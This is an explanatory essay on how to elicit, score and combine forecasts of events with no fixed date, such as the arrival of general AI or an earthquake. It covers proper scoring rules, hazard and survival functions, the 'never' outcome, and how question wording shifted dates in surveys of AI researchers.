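# Eliciting and scoring forecasts about events that may never happen

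## What makes an event with no fixed date hard to forecast and score

An unscheduled event, such as the first general AI system, the next great earthquake or the start of a war, can happen at any time or never. An election is scheduled, so graders can check forecasts of its result soon after a known date. Most methods for checking forecasts were developed for scheduled events such as tomorrow's rainfall, where a grader waits for the outcome and compares it with the forecast. When an event has no date, the grader does not know how long to wait or whether the event will ever happen. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, argue that earlier work on forecasting overlooked this difference, although floods, insolvencies and technological breakthroughs are all unscheduled.

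*When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) is a typical question on Metaculus, an online platform where people post forecasts and earn points for accuracy. A general AI system here means roughly a single system that can handle many kinds of intellectual task. The question opened in August 2020 and closes on 24 December 2199. By late October 2026, some 1,900 people had answered it, and their combined forecast had a median of 8 November 2030, with half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. A copy of the question from early 2025 shows 1.7% of the probability beyond the closing date, a figure that covers both a system built in 2205 and no system ever being built.

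The other question is whether AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. The Metaculus user lbiii (2024) opened it in August 2024 as *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?*, and in October 2025 the combined forecast of 76 people was 2%. According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, had already used it as the "ultimate question" in a study with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalists. The institute had also collected forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 in a 2022 tournament, with the same threshold of 5,000 people. Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives a median of 3% for the AI experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability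 forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts. If the two groups had disagreed about an election, they could have learned from the result within months whose forecasts were better.

### Scoring rules and honest reports

Before anyone can score a forecast, someone has to declare the question answered using criteria written in advance, a step forecasters call resolution. A scoring rule then turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. Here that number is a penalty, so lower is better.

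The oldest rule in wide use is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with being the first, in 1950, to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. Suppose a small firm has announced a new aircraft, and a forecaster believes there is a 20% chance that it will fly within a year. If she reports 20%, she expects a penalty of 0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.128 + 0.032 = 0.16. If she reports 40%, she expects 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.20, so exaggerating raises her expected penalty by 0.04. In general, someone who believes p and reports q expects a penalty of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term does not depend on the report, so the expected penalty is lowest only when q equals p.

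A scoring rule is proper if no other report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse, as with the Brier score. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to what happened, so higher is better. When asked whether a fair die will land on six, she scores 0.72 on average for the honest answer of 17% and 0.80 for an answer of 5%. She therefore does better by understating the chance, which would mislead a reader of her forecasts.

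The same fault can put the wrong forecaster first. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) simulated 10,000 product failures and five people forecasting when each product would fail. One used the best available information correctly, while another had the same information but consistently predicted failure too early. Two strictly proper rules ranked the correct forecaster first, but an improper rule similar to the naive one in the die example gave first place to the one who predicted too early.

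The main alternative to the Brier score is the log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. (For a forecast over continuous time, the probability density takes the place of the probability.) A forecast of 20% gets a penalty of 1.61 if the aircraft flies within the year and 0.22 if it does not. The log score is also strictly proper, but it penalizes small probabilities that turn out wrong much more heavily, which matters a good deal for rare catastrophes. If AI did reduce humanity below 5,000, the Brier penalties would be nearly equal, at 0.99 for the superforecasters' 0.38% and 0.94 for the experts' 3%, but the log penalties would be 5.57 and 3.51. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Propriety therefore does not decide between the two rules, and whoever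 runs a tournament has to choose one with the tournament's purpose in mind.

### Forecasts that cover every date

A single probability for a single year throws away most of what a forecaster thinks about an unscheduled event. Suppose she gives the aircraft a 20% chance of first flying in each of the next three years, and a 40% chance of never flying because the firm gives up. The same belief can take several forms:

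| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | After year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first flight comes in this period | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Date distribution: has flown by the end of the period | 20% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Survival function: has not flown by the end of the period | 80% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Hazard: flies in this period, given no flight before it | 20% | 25% | 33% | 0% |

The date distribution gives the probability that the event has happened by each date, and the survival function gives the probability that it has not. The hazard is the probability that the event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. In the table, each year gets an equal 20%, but the hazard climbs from 20% to 33% because that 20% is divided by a survival probability that shrinks each year. After the third year the date distribution stops rising, and the remaining 40% is the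 probability that the event never happens. A constant hazard of 20% a year would make that probability zero, because the chance that the event has not happened falls to about 1% after twenty years and keeps falling towards zero.

These terms come largely from medicine. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) note in *Survival Analysis Part I* that either the survival function or the hazard can be calculated from the other. In the table, multiplying the chances of getting through each year without a flight gives the survival figure: 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.67 is about 0.40. One of their examples is a group of 825 women in Edinburgh diagnosed with ovarian cancer during the 1990s, of whom 550 had died by the end of 2000. For the other 275, the researchers knew only that they were alive at last contact. This is censoring: knowing only that the event had not happened when observation stopped. A forecaster's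 record is censored in the same way if two years pass and the aircraft has not flown. The comparison with medicine is limited, though, because medical researchers mostly estimate rates for groups of patients and have hundreds of cases to work from, while there will be only one first general AI system.

A grader can again use the log score to score a whole date distribution. If the aircraft first flies in the second year, to which the forecaster gave 20%, her penalty is 1.61, wherever she put the other 80%. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, takes the rest of the distribution into account by adding up the Brier scores for "has it happened by time s?" over all times s. Counting once a year for three years, her forecasts were 20%, 40% and 60% and the answers were no, yes and yes, so her penalty is 0.04 + 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.56. If two other forecasters both gave the second year 20%,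 the CRPS penalty is 0.64 for one who put the remaining 80% on the third year and 1.28 for one who put it on never.

The sum needs a cutoff date. In the aircraft forecast, the date distribution stays at 60% for ever, so each year after the aircraft flies adds another 0.16 and the total grows without limit. When a forecast gives "never" a positive probability, Taggart and colleagues cut off both the forecast and the outcome at a fixed horizon, so that "later" and "never" count as the same outcome.

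### Four difficulties

This arithmetic requires an outcome. For unscheduled events, four things can go wrong in establishing that outcome, and fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

The most obvious difficulty is delay. The extinction question is due to resolve in July 2100. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a dollar paid then is worth less than three cents at the end of 2026. If every possible answer arrives equally late, all the penalties shrink by the same factor, so the honest report still has the best expected score. But forecasters have little incentive to put in effort, and they get no feedback from which to improve. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, add that by the time the most relevant questions resolve, it may be too late for the people who need the forecasts to act.

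Delay causes more trouble when it depends on the answer. Metaculus' FAQ gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. A landing would settle the question at once, but "no" can't be confirmed until the deadline. Hoga and Lehmann sorted 2,005 yes-or-no questions from the platform by hand. They counted 775 scheduled events and 798 that could happen early but not be ruled out early. Another 197 could only be ruled out early, and the remaining 235 were ambiguous, some because either answer could come early. A forecaster who cares more about points this year than points in ten years will give extra weight to the answer that can come soon, so reporting her true belief is no longer her best strategy. Without a deadline, "never" can't be confirmed at all. In early 2025, the forecast for general AI gave a 25% probability that it would arrive before 10 October 2026. That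 date passed with the question still open, which is slight evidence against the forecast but far from a refutation.

Some outcomes would prevent forecasters from being rewarded. If AI reduces the human population from eight billion to fewer than 5,000, probably nobody will score the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of this is 2% and knows that she will receive a Brier penalty only if humanity survives. Her expected penalty for reporting a probability q is then 0.98 × q², which is lowest when she reports zero. The Brier rule is still strictly proper in theory, but its penalty for the case where the catastrophe happens can never be applied. This encourages forecasters to say the event won't happen, whereas impatience over an event such as a Moon landing encourages them to say it will happen soon. A bet on extinction has the same defect, because someone who bets on it and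 wins cannot collect.

Finally, people may disagree about whether the event has happened. General AI has no equivalent of an official election count. Metaculus has a separate question about the first "weakly general" system, and in late October 2026 its median was 3 September 2027, more than three years before the median for the first general one. A good part of any forecast about general AI is therefore a forecast of how somebody will interpret the criteria. The extinction question could also be disputed, because although a population can be counted, the question requires that AI be the cause. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock describe a hypothetical war between great powers in the 2030s, fought with biological and nuclear weapons and made worse by automated ones, that kills at least 600 million people. If such a war killed nearly everyone, the people resolving the question would have to decide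 whether AI had caused the collapse or had only added to a war that people started.

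## Asking when: probability distributions over dates

Few people have a complete probability distribution over dates in mind, so whoever wants the forecast asks for a few numbers or a sketch and fills in the rest. The four common ways of asking can give different answers because people's beliefs are imprecise and inconsistent. In large surveys of AI researchers, a change of wording has moved the answer by decades.

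### Four ways to ask

With **fixed years**, the interviewer picks the dates and asks how likely the event is by each one, such as a first crewed landing on Mars by 2035, 2045 and 2075. Each answer is one point on the forecaster's distribution over dates. A landing by 2035 is also a landing by 2045, so the probabilities can rise or stay level but should never fall as the dates get later. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report discarding answers from 206 participants in a survey of AI researchers because their probabilities fell in later years. Another 67 gave probabilities that added up to 100 and had given falling probabilities elsewhere. They had probably given a probability for each separate period instead of a cumulative one.

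With **fixed probabilities**, the interviewer picks the probabilities and asks for dates, such as the years by which a Mars landing is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The answer for 50% is the forecaster's median. Some probabilities may have no matching date. A forecaster who gives people a 70% chance of ever reaching Mars can name a year for 10% and 50%, but would have to answer "never" for 90%.

Either way, the interviewer ends up with three points, which don't determine a whole curve. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This smooth curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-examined the individual answers and found that where the gamma curve fitted badly, it tended to match two points closely and miss the one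 for 10% or 90%. One participant considered an event 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the probability at 99.98%. Participants only typed in numbers and never saw their curves, so they couldn't object to them.

With a **drawn curve**, the forecaster sees the whole distribution on a screen, adjusts it until it looks right, and submits it. Metaculus collects date forecasts this way. Some evidence suggests that seeing the curve helps. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a review of methods for turning experts' beliefs into numbers, describes a program that displays a person's probability curve together with the scores that would follow from it. In a study with 192 people, the program made their probabilities more accurate and better calibrated, meaning that they more closely matched how often things turned out to be true. But the program showed the curve and scores together,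 so the scores may account for some of the improvement.

The last format is a set of **yes/no deadlines**, such as "Will people land on Mars before 2035?" and "Will people land on Mars before 2045?" The probabilities mean the same as with fixed years, but each question has its own criteria and resolution date, so the early ones can resolve in time for the forecaster to learn from them. Metaculus has used both date questions and deadlines for AI. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened a date question with a range that runs to 2200. In October 2025 the site listed beside it a yes/no question about whether a major AI lab would claim during 2025 to have developed general AI, which stood at 1%. The drawback is that separate questions can get inconsistent answers. If one crowd gives 30% for 2035 and another gives 25% for 2045, the implied probability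 of a landing between those dates is minus 5%.

### "Later" and "never"

Metaculus' forecast for general AI had little probability beyond the end of its range, where "later" and "never" count as the same outcome. In other forecasts that share can be large. Suppose the Mars forecaster gives a 40% probability to people never landing there, and has the following beliefs about the date:

| By the end of | Given that a landing happens | Overall |
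|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 25% | 15% |
| 2042 | 50% | 30% |
| 2055 | 75% | 45% |
| 2070 | 83% | 50% |
| 2100 | 95% | 57% |
| Ever | 100% | 60% |

Each overall figure is 0.6 times the figure to its left. Her median date for a landing on Mars is 2042 if the question assumes that people will land, and 2070 if it allows that they may never do so. The second date is later because the overall curve reaches 50% only when the curve given a landing reaches 0.5 / 0.6, or 83%. In general, if the probability of never is n, the overall median is the date at which the distribution given occurrence reaches 0.5 / (1 − n). If n is above one half, there is no overall median.

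Her 75th percentile does not exist either, because the overall curve never rises above 60%. Her mean date is infinite, because she gives a 40% chance that no landing ever happens, which counts as an infinite wait. The mean given a landing may still be an ordinary year. Anyone who reports a finite mean date from a forecast like this has either left out "never" or replaced it with a large number.

Suppose the question's range ends in 2100. She puts 43% beyond the range, with 3% on "later" and 40% on "never". Another forecaster agrees with her on every date up to 2100 but thinks a landing is close to inevitable in the long run, and splits the 43% into 38% on "later" and 5% on "never". They submit identical forecasts on this question, although she gives a landing a 60% chance of ever happening and the other forecaster gives it 95%.

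One remedy is to ask about occurrence and timing separately. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They then gave the year they expected this, assuming it happened. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and, assuming it happened, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

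The year 2050 is the experts' median date if the event happens before 2100, not the date by which they think it is as likely as not. Multiplying by 0.8, the median probability that it happens before 2100, gives an overall probability of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median in the later 2050s. This conversion is rough because the expert with the median probability need not be the one with the median year. The remaining 20% again covers both the chance that the event happens later and the chance that it never happens.

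In a survey of the Swedish public, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), respondents first said whether AI will or will not lead to computers or robots able to do every type of job as well as people. Those who chose "will" then picked a period, from less than a year to more than twenty years. This is easier to answer than a question about probability, but it sorts people crudely, because someone who is 55% sure it will happen gives a date and someone who is 45% sure does not. The dates therefore describe only the views of people who think it will happen.

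Some surveys about dates do not offer "never" as an answer. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers in May 2024 when an AI system would first have experiences of its own, such as perceiving or feeling pain. Researchers who were given fixed probabilities and asked for the matching years could not choose "never". In a separate question, the median researcher gave a 10% probability that it would never happen, and the mean was 29%. Anyone who gave "never" more than 10% had no true answer to "by what year is it 90% likely?", yet the median answer was 2100. Researchers who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities gave a median of only 70% for 2100. Dreksler and colleagues warn that the missing option may have made the forecasts too early.

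Letting people write "never" may not be enough to elicit that answer. Participants in the survey by Grace and colleagues could write it, and the researchers recorded it as 100,000,000 years in the 2023 results. In 2022 they had used the latest date that anybody else gave. Very few participants seem to have written "never". Adamczewski gives a mean answer of about 457,000 years for the date by which machines would be 90% likely to be able to do every task. About 875 people answered, so roughly four entries of 100,000,000 would produce that mean. The comparison with Dreksler and colleagues is loose, because they asked about a different and more contested event, but it suggests that people seldom volunteer "never" when asked for a number of years.

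The fitted curve then removes any remaining probability that the event never happens, because the cumulative probability of a gamma distribution always approaches 100%. If a participant believes the event has a 60% chance of ever happening, the curve spreads the other 40% over future dates, some of them centuries away.

A forecast of a date can also be conditional on something other than the event happening. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". By this arrival they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers than have the best human researchers working without AI. Suppose a reader takes "probably" to mean 60%, thinks a slowdown is 30% likely, and believes a slowdown would rule out 2027. Her overall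 probability for 2027 is then 0.7 × 60%, or 42%, which makes arrival that year less likely than not.

### How wording moved the dates

The best evidence on question wording comes from the surveys that Grace and colleagues have run for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues, and 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15%. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from October 2025, mentions a further survey in 2024 with results "coming soon", but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treats the 2023 survey as the most recent large survey of experts. Its forecasts are now out of date, but its evidence on wording is still useful because the researchers assigned different wordings to participants at random.

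Half of the participants received fixed years throughout and half received fixed probabilities. One of the events was "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Adamczewski gives median answers for people with fixed probabilities of 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. People with fixed years gave a median probability of 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40 years. So the typical participant gave the event even odds of happening within 20 years when probabilities were fixed, and within 40 years when years were fixed.

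The two ways of asking gave different forecasts even after curves were fitted to the answers and averaged. Grace and colleagues found an even chance after 17 years (2040, counting from 2023) among the 875 people who were given probabilities and asked for years, and after 34 years (2057) among the 837 who were given years and asked for probabilities. The published figure of 2047 comes from pooling the two groups. Giving people fixed years also produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

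It is not clear why this happens. People may treat the numbers in a question as a guide to what a reasonable answer is. A person who reads "10, 20 or 40 years" might think of 20 years as soon, while a person who has to name a date for 90% might be reluctant to write 200 years. The effect is also not universal. Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between fixed-year and fixed-probability questions in the dates at which participants' fitted curves reached 50%. That comparison does not cover the far end of the curves, where the answers for 2100 did diverge.

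A different change of wording had a much larger effect. Some participants forecast when machines would be able to do every task, and others forecast when every occupation would be fully automatable, again meaning that machines could do the work better and more cheaply. The 1,714 answers about tasks gave an even chance by 2047, while the 774 answers about occupations gave an even chance by 2116, 69 years later. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022. Yet occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation.

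Grace and colleagues say that they do not know the cause. Both definitions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," so *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* misdescribes the question when it attributes the later date to a requirement for economic deployment as well as capability. Two other differences seem more likely to explain it. Only the people forecasting tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption, which rules out some of the ways the event could come late or never. And the people forecasting occupations first considered four particular jobs, from truck driver to AI researcher, and named one that they expected to be among the last automated, so they may well have answered with that hardest case in mind.

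Some of the distance to 2116 also comes from extrapolation. Under fixed years, the median participant gave full automation of occupations a probability of 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50, so the date when it reaches 50% has to come from the fitted curve. Adamczewski tried several other families of curves and the combined results hardly changed, but those curves also extrapolated beyond the fiftieth year. The gap between tasks and occupations doesn't depend on the curves, because it also appears under fixed probabilities, where no fitting was needed. There, the median answers for an even chance were 20 years for tasks and 70 years for occupations.

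Changes in the dates from one survey to the next are more reliable than the dates themselves, if the wording stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for tasks moved from 2060 to 2047 and the date for occupations from 2164 to 2116. Even the 34 years from the fixed-years group in 2023 was shorter than the 37 years from both groups combined in 2022. Agreement between surveys that asked different questions is weaker evidence. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports that experts in 2012 and 2013 placed the date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence between 2040 and 2050. The 2023 date for tasks, 2047, falls inside that range, but this could easily be an accident, because wording alone can move a date by 17 or 69 years.

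Readers mostly hear about the earlier date, the one for tasks. Among 20 works citing the 2023 survey, Adamczewski found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the earlier date, and one gave both.

### Combining many people's dates

Whatever the wording, a survey leaves the researchers with hundreds of curves, and they have to decide how to make them into one. Suppose three people forecast the Mars landing:

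| Landing by | Optimist | Moderate | Sceptic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 50% | 20% | 0% | 23% |
| 2050 | 80% | 50% | 2% | 44% |
| 2060 | 90% | 55% | 5% | 50% |
| 2100 | 99% | 70% | 20% | 63% |

The optimist's median is 2040, the moderate's is 2050, and the sceptic's is after 2100, if it exists. The median of the three dates is 2050, but the averaged probability does not reach 50% until 2060. If the sceptic raised her 2050 figure from 2% to 20%, the average would reach 50% ten years earlier, but the median date would still be 2050. The median probability in each row is the moderate's, so it also reaches 50% in 2050. Adamczewski points out that taking the median over years gives the same result as taking it over probabilities.

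One solid argument for averaging the probabilities is that the averaged forecast never gets a worse Brier penalty than its members do on average, because the penalty is the square of the error. If people land by 2050, the three forecasters' penalties for that date average 0.42, and the averaged forecast of 44% gets 0.31. If they do not, the figures are 0.30 and 0.19. The median can do worse than its members' average. If two people say 0%, one says 100% and the event happens, the median forecast gets the maximum penalty of 1, while the three people's penalties average 0.67.

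Averaging the dates themselves does not work, because answers cannot be earlier than today but can be arbitrarily late. With "never" recorded as 100,000,000 years, the mean answer for when there would be a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated was about 784,000 years. Another method, the geometric mean of odds, gives more weight to extreme probabilities than an ordinary average does. It combines 1% and 10% into about 3.2%, and 0.1% and 10% into 1.0%, where the ordinary averages are 5.5% and 5.05%. But a single forecast of 0% makes the result zero, unless someone else forecasts 100%, in which case the result is undefined. Many participants in the AI survey gave forecasts of 0% or 100%.

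Grace and colleagues averaged the probabilities. Adamczewski instead took the median and gave the questions on tasks and occupations equal weight in a single result. The table shows the years in which his versions of the curves reach three levels (for occupations, his rerun gives 2110 where Grace and colleagues report 2116):

| | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, averaged probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
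| Every occupation, averaged probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The year 2843 reflects the influence of a minority more than a typical researcher's view. This minority gives a low probability to full automation of occupations even centuries from now, which keeps the average below 80% long after most participants think automation is almost certain to have happened. In the early years, a different minority gives high probabilities and pulls the average up while most people are still near zero. Averaging therefore spreads the curve out to reflect disagreement, while a median curve suggests more confidence than the group has. Adamczewski prefers the median but rates his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low". He found that the answers on occupations for 2080 and 2100 bunched near 0% and near 100%, so no single date can represent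 both groups. He recommends publishing the spread as well. For automation by 2048, the middle half of participants ranged from 1% to 60%.

The share of forecasters who expect an event by a given date is different from the probability they assign to it. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 for machines that are better than people at every cognitive task, and combines its participants' forecasts by taking the median of their medians. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that half of the same group expected such machines by 2030 and 90% by 2040. A hasty reader could mistake that 90%, which is a proportion of people, for a probability. If ten people each gave a 55% chance by 2040, all ten would expect the machines by then, but their average probability would be 55%.

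## Asking how likely per year: hazard forecasts

An interviewer can ask for a hazard instead of a date. The hazard is usually the chance that an event happens in the next year if it has not happened already. Hazards suit events such as earthquakes and coups, where a forecaster may know roughly how often they happen but has no reason to think one year more likely than another.

### Converting hazards and dates

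The survival function is the product of (1 − hazard) over the years, because an event that has not happened after ten years must have failed to happen in each of them. At a constant hazard of 3% a year, the chance of ten years without the event is 0.97¹⁰, or 0.74, so the chance that it happens within the decade is 26%. Adding 3% ten times gives 30%, which is too high because each year's 3% applies only if the event has not already happened. Over fifty years the sum would be 150%, while the correct probability is 78%.

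If a forecaster gives only one probability P for a period of n years, the matching constant yearly hazard is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). For example, a 50% chance within ten years corresponds to 6.7% a year. But the forecaster may not think the hazard is constant. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake probabilities for California, including one below 10% for the area where the Ridgecrest earthquakes struck in 2019. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, notes that checking such figures before the 30 years are up requires a further assumption, such as a constant yearly risk. On that assumption, the chance of a large earthquake there by 2019 was below 4%. Lehmann would prefer forecasters to give a probability for each year, which would also let a grader apply the log score as each year ends.

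Converting dates into hazards can reveal disagreements that are hard to see in the dates themselves. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answers about machines doing every task imply different hazards depending on how the question was asked. When participants were given years and asked for probabilities, the implied hazard rises from about 1% a year in the first decade to 2.5% in the second, then falls to 1.7% over the next two decades. When a separate group was given probabilities and asked for years, it rises throughout, from 2.1% a year in the first five years to 3.8% over the next fifteen and 5.2% over the thirty after that. These are medians, so it may be that no individual participant held either view, and probably few of them thought about hazards at all.

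### What quiet time does to a forecast

Suppose the hazard stays at 3% a year and the question is whether the event will happen by the end of 2036. At the end of 2026, the probability is 26%. If the event still hasn't happened, the probability should fall to 24% after one year, 14% after five and 3% after nine, because less time remains. The probability that the event happens "within the next ten years" stays at 26% because the end of that window moves forward each year.

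A forecaster can predict that her forecast will probably fall and still have no reason to lower it now, because an unlikely large rise balances the likely small fall. Over the first year, there is a 97% chance that her forecast drops to 24% and a 3% chance that the event happens and her forecast jumps to 100%. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is still 26%.

In practice many people leave their forecast unchanged as time passes without the event. Irvine and Regan, in *Temporal Perceptions and Heuristic Adjustments In Short-term Forecasts* (2014), give the example of a four-hour cruise with a 90% chance of seeing a whale. If three hours pass without a sighting, a constant hazard implies a 44% chance in the last hour. Their data came from a project sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, in which 900 to 1,000 people forecast world events and very few ever revised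 a forecast. Irvine and Regan took 33 questions with arbitrary deadlines, such as whether Italy would restructure or default on its debt by the end of 2011, and automatically lowered the old forecasts. One version moved each forecast in a straight line towards zero at the deadline, and the other assumed a constant hazard. Halfway to the deadline, a 90% forecast becomes 45% in the straight-line version and 68% in the constant-hazard version.

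Both versions got better Brier scores overall than a plain average of the unadjusted forecasts. However, the event happened in only three of the 33 questions, and in those three the adjustment made the scores considerably worse. Any method that pushes forecasts towards zero will look good when few of the events happen, so the result is weaker than it first appears. The constant-hazard version improved scores slightly less when the event didn't happen, but it also worsened them less when the event did.

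It is less clear that people who revise their forecasts by hand do better. Irvine and Regan found that Brier scores improved with the number of updates, but later forecasts benefit from more information, and people who come back to update may be more interested. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* found no overall link between updating and accuracy, but this is weak evidence because one person made 34% of the 9,230 updates and three people made 51%.

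Websites have tried to make revision easier. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* describes a tool that lets users find their oldest forecasts and renew them at the same value with a click. If a question has a deadline, though, renewing the same value later implies a higher hazard. Someone who gave 20% with a year to go and reaffirms it with six months to go has doubled her monthly hazard, from 1.8% to 3.7%. Another remedy is to give old forecasts less weight when combining them. *Kairosis* (2024) does this by estimating when important news last arrived. That helps if somebody has forecast since then, but if all the forecasts are equally old, reweighting them doesn't account for the time that has passed.

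How fast a forecast should fall depends on whether the hazard is constant, rising or falling. The three forecasts below all start at 41% for an event within three years:

| | Hazard in years 1, 2 and 3 | At the start | After one quiet year | After two quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 30%, 12%, 5% | 41% | 16% | 5% |
| Constant | 16%, 16%, 16% | 41% | 30% | 16% |
| Rising | 5%, 12%, 30% | 41% | 38% | 30% |

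The hazard of a new truce collapsing may fall over time if the truce is most fragile in its first months. *Decay Functions*, an essay on adjusting forecasts for time, gives an example of a rising hazard: a deal in negotiations over the US debt ceiling, the legal limit on government borrowing. Neither side wants to give way early, so perhaps 10% of the probability of a deal falls in the first eleven months, 35% in the last two weeks before the final day, and 55% on the final day. If the chance of a deal in time was 80% at the start, it is still 78% after eleven months without one. A forecaster who assumed a constant hazard would have cut it to 13%.

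### When the event may never happen

Suppose a volcano has a 50% chance of being extinct, in which case it will never erupt, and otherwise has a constant 10% chance of erupting each year. A live volcano would stay quiet for ten years with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so after ten quiet years the probability that the volcano is extinct is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.35), or about 74%. In general, if an event starts with probability v of never happening and otherwise has a constant yearly hazard h, then after k years without the event, the probability that it will never happen is v / (v + (1 − v)(1 − h)^k).

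| Quiet years so far | Probability of never | Chance of an eruption in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 63% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 74% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 89% | 1.1% |

The last column is 10% multiplied by the probability that the volcano is live. It falls because the forecaster is learning which kind of volcano she has, even though the volcano itself hasn't changed. Medical statisticians call this a cure model, in which some patients are cured and never relapse, while the rest relapse at some rate. With hundreds of patients, they can estimate the cured share from the level at which the survival curve flattens, but a forecaster with one volcano has to choose the 50% using her own judgment.

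The overall hazard can rise over time even when the event may never happen. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, describe a search for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk, equally likely in any of eight drawers. As the searcher opens empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls from 80% to 67% after four and 33% after seven. Yet the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 10% to 17% and then 33%, because fewer drawers remain. *Hope Function* applies the same reasoning to checking each year whether anyone has created AI. A year without AI raises the chance for the next year if the forecaster believes that AI, if possible, is equally likely to arrive in any year up to some final date. It lowers that chance if she instead assumes a constant rate with no final date.

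### Setting a hazard without a precedent

The volcano's 10% could come from records of similar volcanoes. When an event has never happened, its past frequency is zero, which is rarely a sensible estimate of the hazard. The traditional solution is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened S times in T trials, the rule gives it a chance of (S + 1)/(T + 2) in the next trial. This formula follows from treating every hazard between 0% and 100% as equally likely before the first trial, and it amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

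Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, starts by applying the rule to AGI, by which he means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. AI research began in 1956, so at the end of 2020 there had been 64 yearly trials and no success. The rule therefore gave a hazard of 1/66, or 1.5%, for 2021 and a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson does not believe this figure. The same reasoning would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. With monthly instead of yearly trials, the ten-year chance would have been 99%.

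In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) stop the rule's forecasts from depending on the chosen length of a trial. In their example, a region has gone ten years without an earthquake. Laplace's rule puts the chance of one in the next ten years at 33% if a trial is a decade and 48% if it is a year, and the figure approaches 50% as the trials get shorter. They recommend using that limit, which gives a chance of t/(T + t) that the event happens in the next t years after T years without one. They warn that this is still too high when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is short.

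The time-based rule also needs a start date for the quiet period. At the end of 2026, it gives AGI a 12.5% chance of arriving within ten years if that period began in 1956, and 28% if it began in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable.

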